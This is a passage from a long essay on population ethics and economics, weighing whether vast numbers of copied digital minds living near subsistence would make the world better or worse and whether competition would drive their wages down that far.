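This simple version is too extreme, because it implies that one excellent life outweighs any number of drab ones. Raising the threshold from one excellent life to ten billion doesn't work if we can always rank two populations and the value of adding lives doesn't depend on who else exists. Some number of drab lives, say a million, would then be at least as good as one excellent life. Two million would be at least as good as two excellent lives, and so on, until enough drab lives were at least as good as ten billion excellent ones. Nebel avoids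 this conclusion by giving up the assumption that we can always rank two populations.

His revised rule has a threshold for each kind of good. Suppose these are a million units for important goods and a billion for trivial ones. A population that leads by more than a million important units is better, regardless of the trivial goods. A smaller lead outweighs a loss of trivial goods only in proportion to the thresholds, so a lead of one important unit outweighs a loss of fewer than 1,000 trivial units. If the loss is larger than that, neither population is better.

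Under this rule, a billion excellent minds are better than any number of drab copies. One excellent mind is better than ten copies, but neither better nor worse than a trillion of them. The rule also makes small errors about the zero level less serious. If each copy's life is actually worth −0.01 in trivial goods, a trillion copies still can't outweigh a billion excellent lives.

The implications depend on which goods are important. If autonomy is one, and a life without it scores zero, Bostrom's owned workers would add only trivial value however cheerful their owners made them. An em lawyer who has friends and some freedom and loves contract law might have a positive score, and enough such lawyers could outweigh a smaller, richer population. A version of the Repugnant Conclusion would return if important goods came in tiny amounts. Nebel replies that they may not, because a life may be either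 meaningful or not, or because the important dimension may require a combination of goods that only a fairly good life could contain. A hedonist who gives no kind of pleasure or pain priority over others can't use this solution.

### Small steps down

Gradual decline is a problem for lexical theories. In Pummer's chain of steps, each population is larger than the last and has slightly worse lives. If every such step is an improvement, enough drab lives are better than any given number of excellent ones. To avoid this conclusion, defenders of lexical theories must accept that at some step no increase in numbers makes up for a loss as small as a pinprick.

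Nebel has two answers. First, since he allows incommensurable populations, he can say that the lives before the crucial step are never worse than the lives after it, without saying that they are better. Second, the location of the step is vague. Most of us accept that some lives are excellent and others aren't, though we can't find a neighbouring pair where excellence ends. He adds that the total view also has such a step. In a sequence of turbulent lives, one nanosecond of pleasure separates the last life worth living from the first that isn't, and any number of the former is better than any number of the latter.

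The comparison with the total view only partly succeeds. On the total view, ten billion lives just above zero are hardly better than ten billion just below it. But if important goods can't come in small amounts, moving ten billion lives across Nebel's line makes a difference that no quantity of trivial goods could offset. Nebel has also come to doubt that incommensurability is possible, and without it his theory would become the extreme version.

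Risk raises another difficulty. Suppose we can either give many people a small pleasure for certain or take a chance on producing important goods. If any chance of the important goods takes priority, however small, we would spend everything on long shots. If only a certainty of them takes priority, the priority never affects a real decision. And if the chance must exceed some cut-off, we might have to refuse each of two gambles but accept both together. Nebel's theory avoids this contradiction by applying the thresholds to expected amounts. Taking the chance is then always permissible, but it is required only when the expected gain in important goods is large enough. However, this allows someone to give up pleasures for any number of people in return for a minuscule chance of producing something great.

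### Arrhenius's impossibility theorem

The problems with these theories are connected, as Arrhenius's 2000 paper shows by comparing two populations. The first has many excellent lives and one slightly bad one. The second is a huge, perfectly equal population of drab lives. If we reject the Repugnant Conclusion, and don't let one slightly bad life outweigh any number of excellent ones, the first population should be better for some choice of numbers. But if we also reject the Sadistic Conclusion, replacing the bad life with a vast number of barely good ones can't make the first population worse. Then making everyone equal at a slightly higher average also seems no worse. These two changes turn the first population into the second, so the first can't be better after all.

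That proof assumes that we can rank any two populations. Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, drops the assumption and proves that no population axiology satisfies all five of these conditions:

- *Egalitarian Dominance*: if two populations are the same size, and everyone in the first has the same welfare, higher than anyone's in the second, the first is better.
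- *General Non-Extreme Priority*: a slight gain for one person doesn't outweigh giving excellent lives, instead of barely good ones, to some large enough number of others.
- *Non-Elitism*: instead of one person at a high level and many far below, it is at least as good for everyone to be just below the high level, provided there are enough people.
- *Weak Non-Sadism*: for some number of bad lives at some level of misery, adding any number of good lives is at least as good as adding those bad ones.
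- *Weak Quality Addition*: for some number of excellent lives and some number of terrible ones, adding the excellent lives is at least as good as adding the terrible ones along with any number of drab lives.

Each theory must give up at least one condition.

| Theory | Condition it gives up | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Total view | Weak Quality Addition | Enough drab lives make up for any number of terrible ones and still outweigh the excellent lives |
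| Average view | Weak Non-Sadism | Many good lives can lower the average more than a few terrible ones |
| Critical-level view | Weak Non-Sadism | Enough good lives below *c* are worse than any given number of terrible ones |
| Critical-range view, with a range starting at zero | Weak Non-Sadism and Weak Quality Addition | Both comparisons can come out undecided, where the conditions require "at least as good" |
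| Perfectionist and lexical theories | Non-Elitism | Keeping one life with the best goods can matter more than large gains for many people, or leave the comparison undecided |
| Maximin, which ranks populations by their worst-off member | General Non-Extreme Priority | A slight gain for the worst-off person outweighs any loss to the others |

Lexical theorists can try to keep Non-Elitism by disputing an assumption of the proof. Arrhenius assumes that we can arrange lives in a finite series of levels, each only slightly above the next. If the change from a life with no important goods to a life with some is never slight, Non-Elitism doesn't apply to that step. The change is plausibly never slight if a life is either autonomous or not, but this is much less plausible if autonomy comes in degrees.

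Appealing to values other than welfare doesn't remove the conflict either. Liberty might make a free population better than an unfree one with more welfare, but Arrhenius replies that we can restrict the conditions to populations that differ only in welfare.

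## Views that discount added happiness or give priority to suffering

So far, each of the trillion copies has had the same welfare, but welfare would vary among copies of different people doing different jobs. Suppose that their lifetime welfare follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1. Their total welfare is 100 billion units, so on the total view they are a gain. But about 46% of them, or 460 billion, have lives below the zero level, and nearly a billion are below −3. The good lives add up to about 451 billion units and the bad ones to about −351 billion.

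If misery counts even 1.3 times as much as happiness, the good lives no longer make up for the bad ones. The result depends on the spread of welfare as well as the mean. With a standard deviation of 0.03, only about 0.04% of the lives would be below zero, and none far below. Copies of a single contented lawyer might vary this little, but copies of many different people, some with cruel employers or botched edits, would probably vary more.

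### The Very Repugnant Conclusion

The total view implies the Very Repugnant Conclusion: for any population with excellent lives, and any number of terrible lives, however bad, a population made up of those terrible lives and a huge number of lives barely worth living would be better. For example, ten billion people at welfare level 100 have a total welfare of one trillion. Ten billion people at −100, together with more than 20 trillion at 0.1, have a higher total.

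*The Very Repugnant Conclusion*, an online post, suggests that this seems worse than Parfit's original conclusion because it offends our concern for equality and for the worst off, or because of the nature of suffering. Huemer could reply that we are again underestimating how much 20 trillion small benefits add up to. But even someone who adds them up correctly may deny that one person's mild pleasure makes up for another's agony. The two main ways to deny this are to hold that the happiness of additional people gives us no reason to create them, or that some suffering is too bad for any amount of happiness to outweigh.

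### Making people happy and making happy people

The procreative asymmetry is the claim that a life's expected misery is a reason not to create it, but its expected happiness is not a reason to create it. If it is true, the 460 billion bad lives count against creating the copies, and the 540 billion good ones don't count in favour.

The classic defence is Jan Narveson's *Utilitarianism and New Generations* (1967), which answers the objection that utilitarians must have as many happy children as they can. Narveson argues that whenever we have a duty, we must be able to say whose happiness is at stake. He imagines the king of Fervia announcing that the general happiness of the Fervians is about to rise. It turns out that a city of very happy Martians is joining the country, so the average goes up but no Fervian is happier than before. Narveson thinks a happy baby raises the general happiness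 in the same empty sense, since the baby didn't exist before and so hasn't become happier.

By the same reasoning, a miserable baby isn't unhappier than it used to be, so Narveson needs a separate argument against creating it. He bases this argument on the logical form of duties. The duty to relieve suffering applies to each person who suffers, so a couple can't breach it towards a child they never have. If they knowingly have a child with an incurable, painful disease, they bring about suffering they could have prevented. Nobody breaches a duty when a happy child fails to exist. Similarly, we ought to keep our promises, but we needn't make as many as possible.

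This argument depends on which duties we start with. Narveson noticed that if we had a duty to make everyone as happy as possible, we would breach it by having almost any child, so he denied that there is such a duty. His argument also doesn't refute the view that good lives make the world better, whether or not anyone has a duty to create them. He later came closer to that view in *Population and Having Children Now*, where he says that the existence of people with good lives is a good thing, and to that extent a reason for having them, although it isn't a benefit to them. He still denies that we have any general obligation to produce happiness.

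### The non-identity problem

Narveson's early view is person-affecting, meaning that one act can be worse than another only if it is worse for somebody. Such views have trouble with choices about which people will exist. Suppose a woman can conceive now and have a moderately happy child, or wait and have a different child, who would be very happy. If waiting would be no burden to her, almost everyone thinks she has a strong reason to wait. But if she doesn't wait, it is hard to say whom she has harmed. The child she has is glad to be alive and could not have had the other child's life. Parfit called this the non-identity problem.

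The same problem affects large-scale policies. A policy that uses up natural resources also changes who meets whom and when they conceive. After a century or two, everyone alive may owe their existence to the policy, so it has made none of them worse off, however poor they are. An employer of digital minds could face the problem every day. If she starts a million workers at welfare level 0.01 when she could have started a million different ones at level 5, none of her workers can complain of being made worse off, because they would not otherwise have existed.

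One solution is to adopt the total view, on which it doesn't matter who enjoys the welfare. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this brings back the Repugnant Conclusion.

Another approach is to restrict whose welfare counts. Frick (2014), in *'Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People'*, a doctoral dissertation, shows how several restrictions fail:

- If only people who exist now count, we have no reason to avoid creating a miserable child.
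- If only people who ever actually exist count, whether an act is wrong can depend on whether we do it. Suppose we must create either J, who will live in agony for 25 years, or K, who will live in agony for 50. If we create J, only J's suffering counts, so we should have created K. If we create K, we should have created J.
- If everyone's misery counts, but only the happiness of people who will exist whatever we do, we get the procreative asymmetry. But the woman then has no reason to wait for the happier child, because neither child will exist whatever she does.

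Person-affecting comparisons can also violate transitivity. Take Huemer's three worlds again: a million people at level 100 (A), the same million at 101 with 99 million others at level 1 (A+), and all 100 million at level 3 (Z). Suppose we compare two worlds by adding up gains and losses to the people who exist in both. Then A+ is better than A, because the original million gain. Z is better than A+, because the others gain 198 million units in total and the original million lose 98 million. But A is better than Z, because only the original million exist in both worlds, and they do far better in A. So each world is worse than one of the others.

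### Reasons that depend on a person's existence

Frick thinks that the failed restrictions on the total view change whose well-being matters, when they should change how it matters. On the total view, well-being is something to produce, and people are the places where it occurs. In Frick's view, well-being matters because people matter, so our reasons to benefit a person are conditional on her existence.

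He states the basic requirement as a reason to (if I create a person, ensure that her life is at least worth living). The brackets show that the reason covers the whole conditional, so we can comply with it by creating someone with a good life or by creating nobody. If the person's life would unavoidably be bad, we can comply only by not creating her. If her life would be good, we comply whether or not we create her, so we have no reason to create her. Without the brackets, the reason would arise only if we created the person, so it couldn't count against creating her.

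Frick compares this to climbing Mount Everest. Not having an oxygen mask is a reason not to climb, but having one is not a reason to climb.

To solve the non-identity problem, Frick adds that if we are going to create somebody, we have a reason to create the person whose life would go better. The woman should therefore wait for the happier child if she has a child at all, and an employer should start the workers at level 5 if she starts any. Neither has a reason to create anyone, however. To connect these claims about reasons with a ranking of outcomes, Frick gives up a version of the principle that the comparison between two outcomes never depends on which other options are available. This lets him resist the mere addition argument, but it makes his view unsuitable for anyone who wants a single ranking of all possible populations.

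Bykvist and Campbell (2025), in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, find Frick's account more plausible than its predecessors but object that it relies on a further asymmetry that he doesn't explain. This seems right. Frick argues that if a person never exists, her lack of happiness is no cause for concern, because there is nobody who lacks it. But if a miserable person is never created, there is also nobody who is spared the misery. To distinguish the two cases, Frick treats well-being as a standard that we can fail to meet but get no credit for meeting. He admits that this idea is itself asymmetrical, and a defender of the total view has little reason to accept it. Frick can still explain what the procreation asymmetry has in common with promising, which is useful to people who already believe in the procreation asymmetry.

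Those people face a practical worry. Any child might have a wretched life, so if happiness never counts in favour of having children, it may seem that we should stop having them. Frick replies that we should discount each possible child's complaint by how unlikely it is, and weigh it against the certain and heavy burden of forbidding people to become parents. This is a reasonable defence of ordinary parents, but a much weaker defence of an employer whose workers each have a 46% chance of a bad life, and who would lose only some profit by not creating them.

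The asymmetry also makes it harder to explain what would be bad about human extinction. The philosopher Jonathan Glover imagines a drug that would make everyone alive blissfully happy but infertile. He thinks it would be wrong to let humanity end this way, even though nobody would be worse off. Frick agrees that we should preserve humanity, but he appeals to the value of humanity itself rather than the happiness of future people. This reason may favour keeping some minds in existence, but it is hard to see why it would favour a trillion over a billion.

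### Benatar's case against coming into existence

David Benatar argues that coming into existence is always a harm. If a person exists, her pain is bad and her pleasure is good. If she never exists, Benatar thinks the absence of pain is good even though nobody enjoys it, but the absence of pleasure isn't bad, because nobody is deprived of it. So never existing is better as regards pain and no worse as regards pleasure. On his view, even a blissful life with a single pinprick harms the person who lives it, and all trillion copies would be worse off for having come into existence.

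Benatar sets a higher standard for a life worth starting than for a life worth continuing, because someone who already exists usually has an interest in continuing to live, and a merely possible person has none. He therefore doesn't conclude that people should end their lives. We can accept his distinction between starting and continuing a life without accepting that no life is worth starting.

The standard reply is that Benatar treats pain and pleasure inconsistently. If the absence of pain can be good without anyone to enjoy it, the absence of pleasure can presumably be bad without anyone to miss it. If neither absence matters unless somebody exists, then never existing is neither good nor bad, and a life with more good than bad compares well with never existing. Benatar can answer that his asymmetry explains why we have a duty not to create miserable people but no duty to create happy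 ones. But Frick tries to explain the same judgements with a requirement that any life worth living satisfies, even if it contains minor pains. If his explanation is at least as good as Benatar's, the judgements don't support the claim that all lives are harms.

In his later paper, Narveson asks why it isn't enough that the good in a life outweighs the bad. We think a dentist's patient does well to accept some pain for healthy teeth, and many old people in considerable pain still prefer living to dying. The patient has agreed to the pain, which nobody can do before they exist, but lack of consent is a different objection from Benatar's and doesn't show that a good life is worse than none.

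### Suffering that no happiness outweighs

Someone can think good lives improve the world and still doubt that they make up for the worst suffering. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *On purported positive goods outweighing suffering* describes views on which creating something good in one place can't cancel a problem somewhere else. On related views, extreme suffering matters more than anything else, though pleasure may outweigh milder suffering.

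Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, derives a view of this second kind from principles that many people would accept. He doesn't endorse the conclusion, which is that some lives are so terrible that adding even one of them makes the world worse, no matter how many excellent lives we add with it. His argument has two main premises:

- *Agony*: some number of tortured lives, such as ten billion, is worse than any number of lives that are only slightly bad.
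- *Outweighing*: any number of good lives, however excellent, can be outweighed by enough bad lives, even if each of them is only slightly bad.

He also assumes that we can rank any two populations, that "at least as good as" is transitive, and that people unaffected by a choice make no difference to which option is better.

The first step is to show that even one tortured life, not just ten billion, is worse than any number of slightly bad ones. Suppose that one tortured life were no worse than a million slightly bad ones. Then two tortured lives would be no worse than two million slightly bad ones and, adding one tortured life at a time, ten billion would be no worse than ten million billion slightly bad ones. This contradicts *Agony*. The same reasoning works for any other number in place of a million.

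According to *Outweighing*, adding a trillion people at level 100 along with enough slightly bad lives would be worse than adding nobody. A single tortured life is worse than all those slightly bad lives, so adding the trillion excellent lives along with one tortured life would also be worse than adding nobody.

If this is right, the number of terrible lives matters, not their share of the population. Suppose a tortured life is one below −5. In the bell curve with a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1, fewer than one life in five million is that bad, but a trillion copies would include about 170,000 such lives. Any one of them would be enough to make adding the whole population worse than adding no one.

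The main problem is that human extinction, or the end of all sentient life, starts to look desirable, since the future will almost certainly contain some terrible lives. Mogensen mentions two ways to soften this conclusion. We could set the threshold so low that we aren't sure anyone will ever live a life below it. The conclusion is also only about which outcomes are better, so we might have other moral reasons to preserve humanity.

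Intuitions about stories like Ursula Le Guin's "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas", in which a whole city's happiness depends on one child's misery, do little to settle whether the conclusion is true. Mogensen suspects that readers object to the citizens using the child for their own benefit. He imagines a variant in which the child lives in a distant country and the city gains nothing from her suffering, but helping her would destroy the city's happiness. In this case, he no longer feels that the happiness must be sacrificed. The philosopher Jamie Mayerfeld has the opposite reaction to a similar case.

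### Which premise to reject

It doesn't help much to give up the assumption that we can rank any two populations, though this seems the easiest way to resist the argument. Without that assumption, the argument still shows that there is some number of tortured lives, such as ten billion, that no amount of happiness can outweigh. Mogensen cites an estimate that we should expect 10²⁸ future people, even on conservative assumptions. Ten billion tortured lives would then be one in every billion billion lives.

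A few philosophers, such as Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels, reject transitivity, but Mogensen says he can't take this option seriously. Letting unaffected people make a difference would reintroduce the problem of the ancient Egyptians.

That leaves the two main premises. The total view implies that *Agony* is false. Ten billion people at −100 have a total of −1 trillion, so slightly more than ten trillion people at −0.1 would be worse. Philosophers call this the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion, and many find it as hard to believe as the original, though Blackorby and colleagues say they can't see what is repugnant about it. We could instead call the two populations incomparable. But if we keep the other premises, a future with enough tortured lives is then not better than no future at all, however many blissful lives it contains.

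*Outweighing* is less familiar and may be easier to reject. Lexical theories such as Nebel's reject it because they hold that enough important goods outweigh any number of slightly bad lives. But this reply works only for a world that contains excellent lives. If competition leaves only workers with drab lives, some slightly above the zero level and some slightly below, there are no important goods to outweigh the slightly bad lives, and the world's value still depends on how the small positive and negative amounts add up.

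## Would competition drive incomes down to subsistence?

Workers will have barely good or barely bad lives only if incomes fall to subsistence. Average income falls whenever the number of people, or of minds, grows faster than total output. For the past two centuries output has grown faster, so incomes have risen. Bostrom attributes this to two limits on population growth: people want fewer children than they could have, and children take years to grow up. Copying would remove the second limit, and he thinks a population of uploads could double in days.

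Suppose output doubles every 30 days, far faster than any economy has grown, while the number of copied minds doubles every day. After ten days there is 1.26 times as much output and 1,024 times as many minds, so income per mind has fallen about 800-fold. If each mind began with an income of 100 times its running cost, average income would fall to the running cost within a week. Bostrom adds that a welfare programme guaranteeing every new upload a minimum income would soon go bankrupt, however well the economy was doing.

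In practice, copying would be slower, because every copy needs a machine and factories can't double the stock of machines daily. The minds still wouldn't stay rich, because if anyone may run a copy, people will bid up the rent on the available machines until it roughly equals what a mind can earn on one. The gain then goes to the machines' owners.

The example also treats output as independent of the number of minds, although the minds are workers. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, uses a standard formula that includes them:

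- *Y* = *A* × *L*ᵃ × *K*ᵇ × *W*ᶜ

Here *Y* is output, *A* is the level of technology, *L* is the number of workers (human or artificial), *K* is physical capital such as factories and railways, and *W* is land. The exponents add up to 1. In a competitive market, the wage equals what one more worker adds to output. With exponents of 0.6 for workers, 0.3 for capital and 0.1 for land, the wage falls about 16-fold if the number of workers alone grows 1,000-fold. If capital also grows 1,000-fold, the wage only halves, and doubling the level of technology would offset that fall.

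Barnett thinks AI could speed up invention enough to keep wages stable or rising for many years. But he doesn't expect technology to improve forever. Growth of just 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once invention slows, adding workers to the same land lowers wages, as it did for farmers.

### Birth rates in the long run

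Hanson thinks that even without digital minds, people would eventually return to subsistence. He argues, in a passage Caplan quotes in *Good News About Subsistence*, that if enough people are free to choose how many children they have, a substantial fraction will in time have a heritable inclination to double their numbers at least every century. If the economy doubles more slowly than that, income per person must fall until people can't afford more children.

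Suppose 10 million of the world's 10 billion people belong to a group that doubles every century, while the rest of the population stays constant. After a thousand years, the group outnumbers the rest. Settling space would not help for long. Bostrom notes that even if we expanded in all directions at the speed of light, our resources would grow only with the square of time. Between years 1,000 and 2,000 of such an expansion, resources would quadruple, while a population doubling every century would grow a thousandfold.

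So far, birth rates have eventually fallen as incomes rose, contrary to Malthus's assumption that births rise with income. Devereaux, in his post on ACOUP, describes the demographic transition, in which death rates fall first, the population shoots up, and then birth rates fall too. Nearly every society has gone through this as it became richer and better educated, and latecomers have often done so faster. He expects the world's population to peak later this century at around 10.5 billion, and farmers can already grow enough food for that many.

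Hanson's argument can hold even if the average birth rate falls, because a small group with a high rate could still be growing. But that group would have to keep its high birth rate for a very long time. Bostrom cites studies that found a genetic influence on how many children people have, and one found that Catholic women had about 20% more children than women of other religions. His most striking example, the Hutterites, relies on a 1953 study, and Hutterite families have become smaller since. Enough of the group's children also have to stay in it. A group with enough births to double every century won't grow if half its members leave in that time and adopt their neighbours' habits.

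This argument is weak as a prediction about the next few centuries of human history, because a thousand years is a long time for a subculture to resist the society around it. It is much stronger for digital minds, because a lineage that likes copying itself could pass on that preference through ten doublings in two weeks.

Caplan agrees with Hanson about the very long run but thinks families could opt out by having fewer children and putting the savings into a trust that owns land and other assets whose value rises with population. Their descendants would be a shrinking share of humanity, but they need not become poorer or die out. Caplan also thinks "subsistence" would be less grim than it sounds. The average person could afford only two children, but anyone who had one fewer could buy an enormous amount of entertainment instead. In his view, our descendants would care more about children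 than we do.

### Were farming societies at subsistence?

Income per person hardly grew for most of the human past, as the Malthusian model predicts, and Hanson cites this as support for Malthus. Clark's English wages fit less neatly. The wheat wage halved between 1400 and 1650, although the population was stable at both dates. The model can explain this only if the birth and death schedules changed in between. Unless someone can measure those schedules independently, the model will fit almost any wage.

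Devereaux accepts that wages often fell before a great plague and rose after it, but he denies that farming societies spent most of their time at the limit. Farming reached Britain only about 6,500 years ago, and the world's population has risen more or less continuously since farming began, without levelling off. New techniques, trade, mills and draught animals created what he calls "headroom", and populations grew slowly enough that an invasion, a plague or another invention usually came before they had used it up. Late medieval peasants also seem to have owned more metal tools than earlier ones, even where their wages bought no more grain.

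How long income stays well above subsistence depends on how strongly births and deaths respond to income. In the invented economy, the population initially grew by 2% a year after the harvest doubled, and income falls back to within 10% of the subsistence level after about 85 years. If births and deaths respond only a tenth as strongly, the population initially grows by 0.2% a year, and the same fall takes about 850 years.

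But a population that never stops growing may still be poor. Suppose that improvements in farming let the population grow by 0.05% a year indefinitely. With the strong response, income settles at 10.25, barely above the subsistence level of 10. With the weak one, it settles at 12.5. So the continuous growth that Devereaux describes doesn't by itself refute Malthus. Devereaux's case depends on the response having been weak, and the rise in material comforts is some evidence that people weren't always close to subsistence.

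Even if Devereaux is right about farmers, his argument gives little reassurance about digital minds, because farmers stayed above subsistence only as long as they multiplied slowly. He also warns against projecting an unusual period of growth forever, as he thinks Malthus did, and that warning also applies to forecasts of endless copying.

### Low wages and rich owners

Low wages don't make everybody poor. After a conversation with Hanson, Caplan summed up their shared view on Econlib (2011) as "Simon for people, Malthus for robots", referring to the economist Julian Simon, who argued that growing populations make people richer. In their view, wages for humans and machines alike would fall to the cost of running a machine, because machines would be cheap and nearly perfect substitutes for workers. Biological humans would also own land, capital and the machines, while the machines would have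 only their wages.

Suppose a machine that does a clerk's job costs 12 a day to run, and a human clerk needs 50 a day for food and housing. The wage falls to 12, so the clerk needs 38 a day from somewhere else. At a return of 5% a year, that takes savings of about 277,000. Someone with ten times as much is comfortable, while someone with no savings can't survive by working. In an economy with only human workers, the Malthusian process would bring wages back up to human subsistence, but Barnett points out that wages can stay below that level when machines do the same work.

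In January 2025 he put the chance that human wages fall below subsistence at roughly one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. These are informal guesses about wages, not living standards. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that full automation would probably make most people much better off even as wages collapsed, because people also have other income, such as returns on investments. They wrote this for Mechanize, a company with an interest in automation.

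Commenters on Econlib objected that most people own little capital and that land rents would soar. Barnett agrees that land could become too expensive for growing food if it could hold computers instead. But cheap automated goods don't always push rents up. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) models an economy with automated goods and a fixed supply of something like land, and finds that rents depend on how much people spend on the automated goods, not just on their price. Suppose a household spends 60 of its 100 units of income on such goods and their price halves. If it buys the same amount as before, it has 30 more to spend on housing, so rents rise. If it buys three times as much, it spends 90 on the goods and has less left for housing, so rents fall.

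In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) expect full automation to make inequality grow without end. Until now, people who accumulated capital have run into a limit, because capital loses value when there aren't enough workers to use it. Machines that could replace those workers would remove this limit. According to Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), Trammell and Patel regard a global progressive tax on capital as essentially the only way to stop inequality from becoming extreme.

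A digital mind could in principle own capital too, and could then be well off while earning a subsistence wage. But each time it copied itself, it would have to share its capital with the copy or leave the copy with nothing. The lineages that copied least would therefore benefit most from capital, but the typical mind would come from a lineage that copied more.

### What recent models say about wages

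Workers' share of output can fall while their wages rise. If output per worker is 100 and workers receive 60% of it, the wage is 60. If automation raises output per worker to 130 and cuts their share to 50%, the wage is 65. *Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) estimates that workers' share in the United States and eleven other industrialised countries is still above the level that would maximise wages, so more automation should raise them. The paper assumes a competitive economy with constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling every input doubles output.

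Whether this continues depends on how easily AI can replace workers. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is infinite for perfect substitutes. In the model in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), more AI lowers labour's share of income if the elasticity is above 1, but lowers wages only if it is above a higher threshold, which is 3 if physical capital earns a third of output. A copy of a worker is a perfect substitute for that worker, so in this model more copies lower wages unless physical capital also grows.

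Wages could also fall before machines can do everything. In *AGI Scenarios*, a 2024 model by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, labour stops being scarce once the automated share of tasks passes a threshold, and wages fall even though people still do some of the work.

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) assumes that computers can do every kind of work with a finite amount of computing, and that the supply of computing grows without limit. It also assumes competition and constant returns. In the long run, nobody would pay a worker more than a computer would cost for the same job, so wages settle at or below that cost. Output keeps growing with the supply of computing but wages don't, and labour's share of income approaches zero.

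Total wages nevertheless end up higher than in an economy without AI. Restrepo reasons that a group of workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so competition ensures that they earn at least as much outside it. The argument breaks down if the zone also needs land or energy, because its workers would have to compete with the AI economy for them. Restrepo thinks the resulting losses would be limited, since AI would help expand the supply of both.

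He is writing about human workers, but his model has a bleaker implication for digital minds. If a job pays exactly the cost of the computing needed to do it, a digital mind that does the job and pays for its own computing has nothing left over. So human wages could be higher than they are today even while every digital worker lives at subsistence.

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian's *Discussion* (2025) questions several of Restrepo's assumptions. Scarce materials such as rare earths might limit growth, so that doubling labour and computing wouldn't double output. Restrepo compares full automation with no automation, but workers might still lose in moving from today's partial automation to full automation. Computing may not keep growing so fast, either. Microprocessor performance improved by 52% a year between 1994 and 2003 but by only 4% a year between 2015 and 2018, though chips designed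 for parallel work have kept improving for longer.

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) changes a different assumption. If essential physical tasks need much more computing than is available, people continue to do them and labour keeps a positive share of income. Both criticisms are mainly reasons to expect human wages to hold up for longer. They are weaker reasons to expect the same for a digital mind in an office job, because its copies could replace it straight away.

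Even dramatic scenarios for the next few years leave wages far above subsistence. In the most extreme of Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, GDP is 32% higher by 2030 and wages in cognitive occupations are 11.5% lower than they would have been without AI, while other wages grow faster. These models support the claim that cheap substitutes can hold wages down, but they don't test the whole Malthusian process because none of them includes minds that copy themselves and keep what they earn.

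### What would stop a defector

Suppose most minds would rather stay few and rich, but one defector keeps copying itself. If it doubled every day and could get enough hardware, it would become more than a trillion minds in 40 days. Any limit on copying would therefore have to take effect quickly, and the easiest way to enforce one would probably be to control the hardware.

Incomes might stay above subsistence even without enforcement. Perhaps there is no limit to the value people can get from each atom. As one commenter on Econlib pointed out, every mind can enjoy the same joke or virtual world at almost no extra cost. This could make poor lives much more pleasant, but each mind would still need its own computing power, and growth would have to outpace copying forever. Wars and disasters might also keep the population down. But if a disaster deleted 99.9% of all copies and spared the machines,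 the survivors would replace them in ten days by doubling daily. Ideas that persuade people to have few children have worked well so far, but any lineage that resisted them would gradually take over.

Competition between countries might also limit numbers, but only by ruling out copies that cost more than they contribute. A defector that made such copies would weaken itself, because a country that spends too much on supporting minds and too little on factories and weapons will fall behind. The most powerful country would keep making copies until the last one produced just enough to cover its running cost, which is the subsistence level. Its workers would earn more only if the government chose to share the surplus with them.

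A single country could instead forbid copying beyond some limit and defend its borders. With a strong enough defence, such as nuclear deterrence, its inhabitants might stay rich for a long time. The rest of the world could still fill up with poor minds, so the typical income worldwide would hardly change. Bostrom doubts that the country would be safe, since rivals that devoted everything to growth would eventually overtake it. If its leaders expected this, they might abandon the limit well before anyone attacked.

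Another proposal is to give every new mind an endowment. *Superintelligence 17*, another post from the reading group on Bostrom's book, explains that the effect depends on who pays. If the money comes from a common pool, most of it goes to those who make the most copies, and the population grows until the pool is empty. If copiers have to pay, their own wealth limits how many copies they can make. A lawyer with 100 units who must keep 20 and give 20 to each copy can make only four.

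The copier has a reason to cheat, because a rival who gives his copies nothing can make far more of them. So the authorities would have to find unregistered copies wherever they were made. If each copy gets a vote, a lineage that wants to abolish the endowment rule can also make enough copies to win a majority. A participant in the reading group observed that it will be hard to let every mind vote and reproduce while preventing people from buying elections.

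Caplan's family trusts and Hanson's rich humans both rely on secure property. Secure property lets cautious families stay rich whatever their neighbours do, so it is the only one of these measures that works even if some people defect. But it can't raise the income of the defectors' copies, and it doesn't protect resources that nobody owns yet, such as most of space. The fast-growing majority might also get governments to rewrite the law in its favour, or steal the minority's property. Bostrom accepts that some of the minority might survive a general struggle by joining the winning side, especially if advanced minds could bind themselves permanently to an alliance. But an alliance that had beaten everyone else and could hold its members to their promises would be a kind of singleton.

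Bostrom thinks it would be safer and take fewer resources to set up a singleton, a world order with one highest authority, without such a struggle. Preventing ruthless competitors from coming into existence wouldn't be enough, because some people alive today would happily make as many copies of themselves as they could. A singleton could tax or ban the most dangerous kinds of growth without being overtaken, since it would have no rivals. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, or even a shared moral code with some means of enforcement.

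The singleton would have to stop any group of its own members from growing strong enough to overthrow it, including settlers many light years away. Bostrom suggests giving all settlers a basic desire to obey its laws, one of which would require them to pass this desire on to their offspring. Nobody has the technology to do this, but he thinks a singleton could delay settling space until it had the technology.

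A singleton with the power to limit copying could also do a great deal of harm. Bostrom warns that it could make an oppressive regime global and permanent, and he doesn't claim that we should try to create a singleton now. A singleton also wouldn't guarantee high incomes. If its rulers wanted as many workers as possible, they could hold every mind at subsistence, and no rival could offer those minds anything better.

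## Where does the zero level lie among poor human beings?

If incomes fall to subsistence, it matters how good a life that income can buy. Researchers can't yet question poor digital minds, but they have questioned many poor people and asked others to imagine being poor. Hanson relies on surveys in which most poor people call themselves happy, while Tännsjö and Ryberg doubt that even comfortable lives are far above the zero level. Neither side's evidence shows at what level of happiness or income a life stops being good for the person living it, but several other kinds of research address that question more directly.

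### Forty-four years in poverty or four as you are

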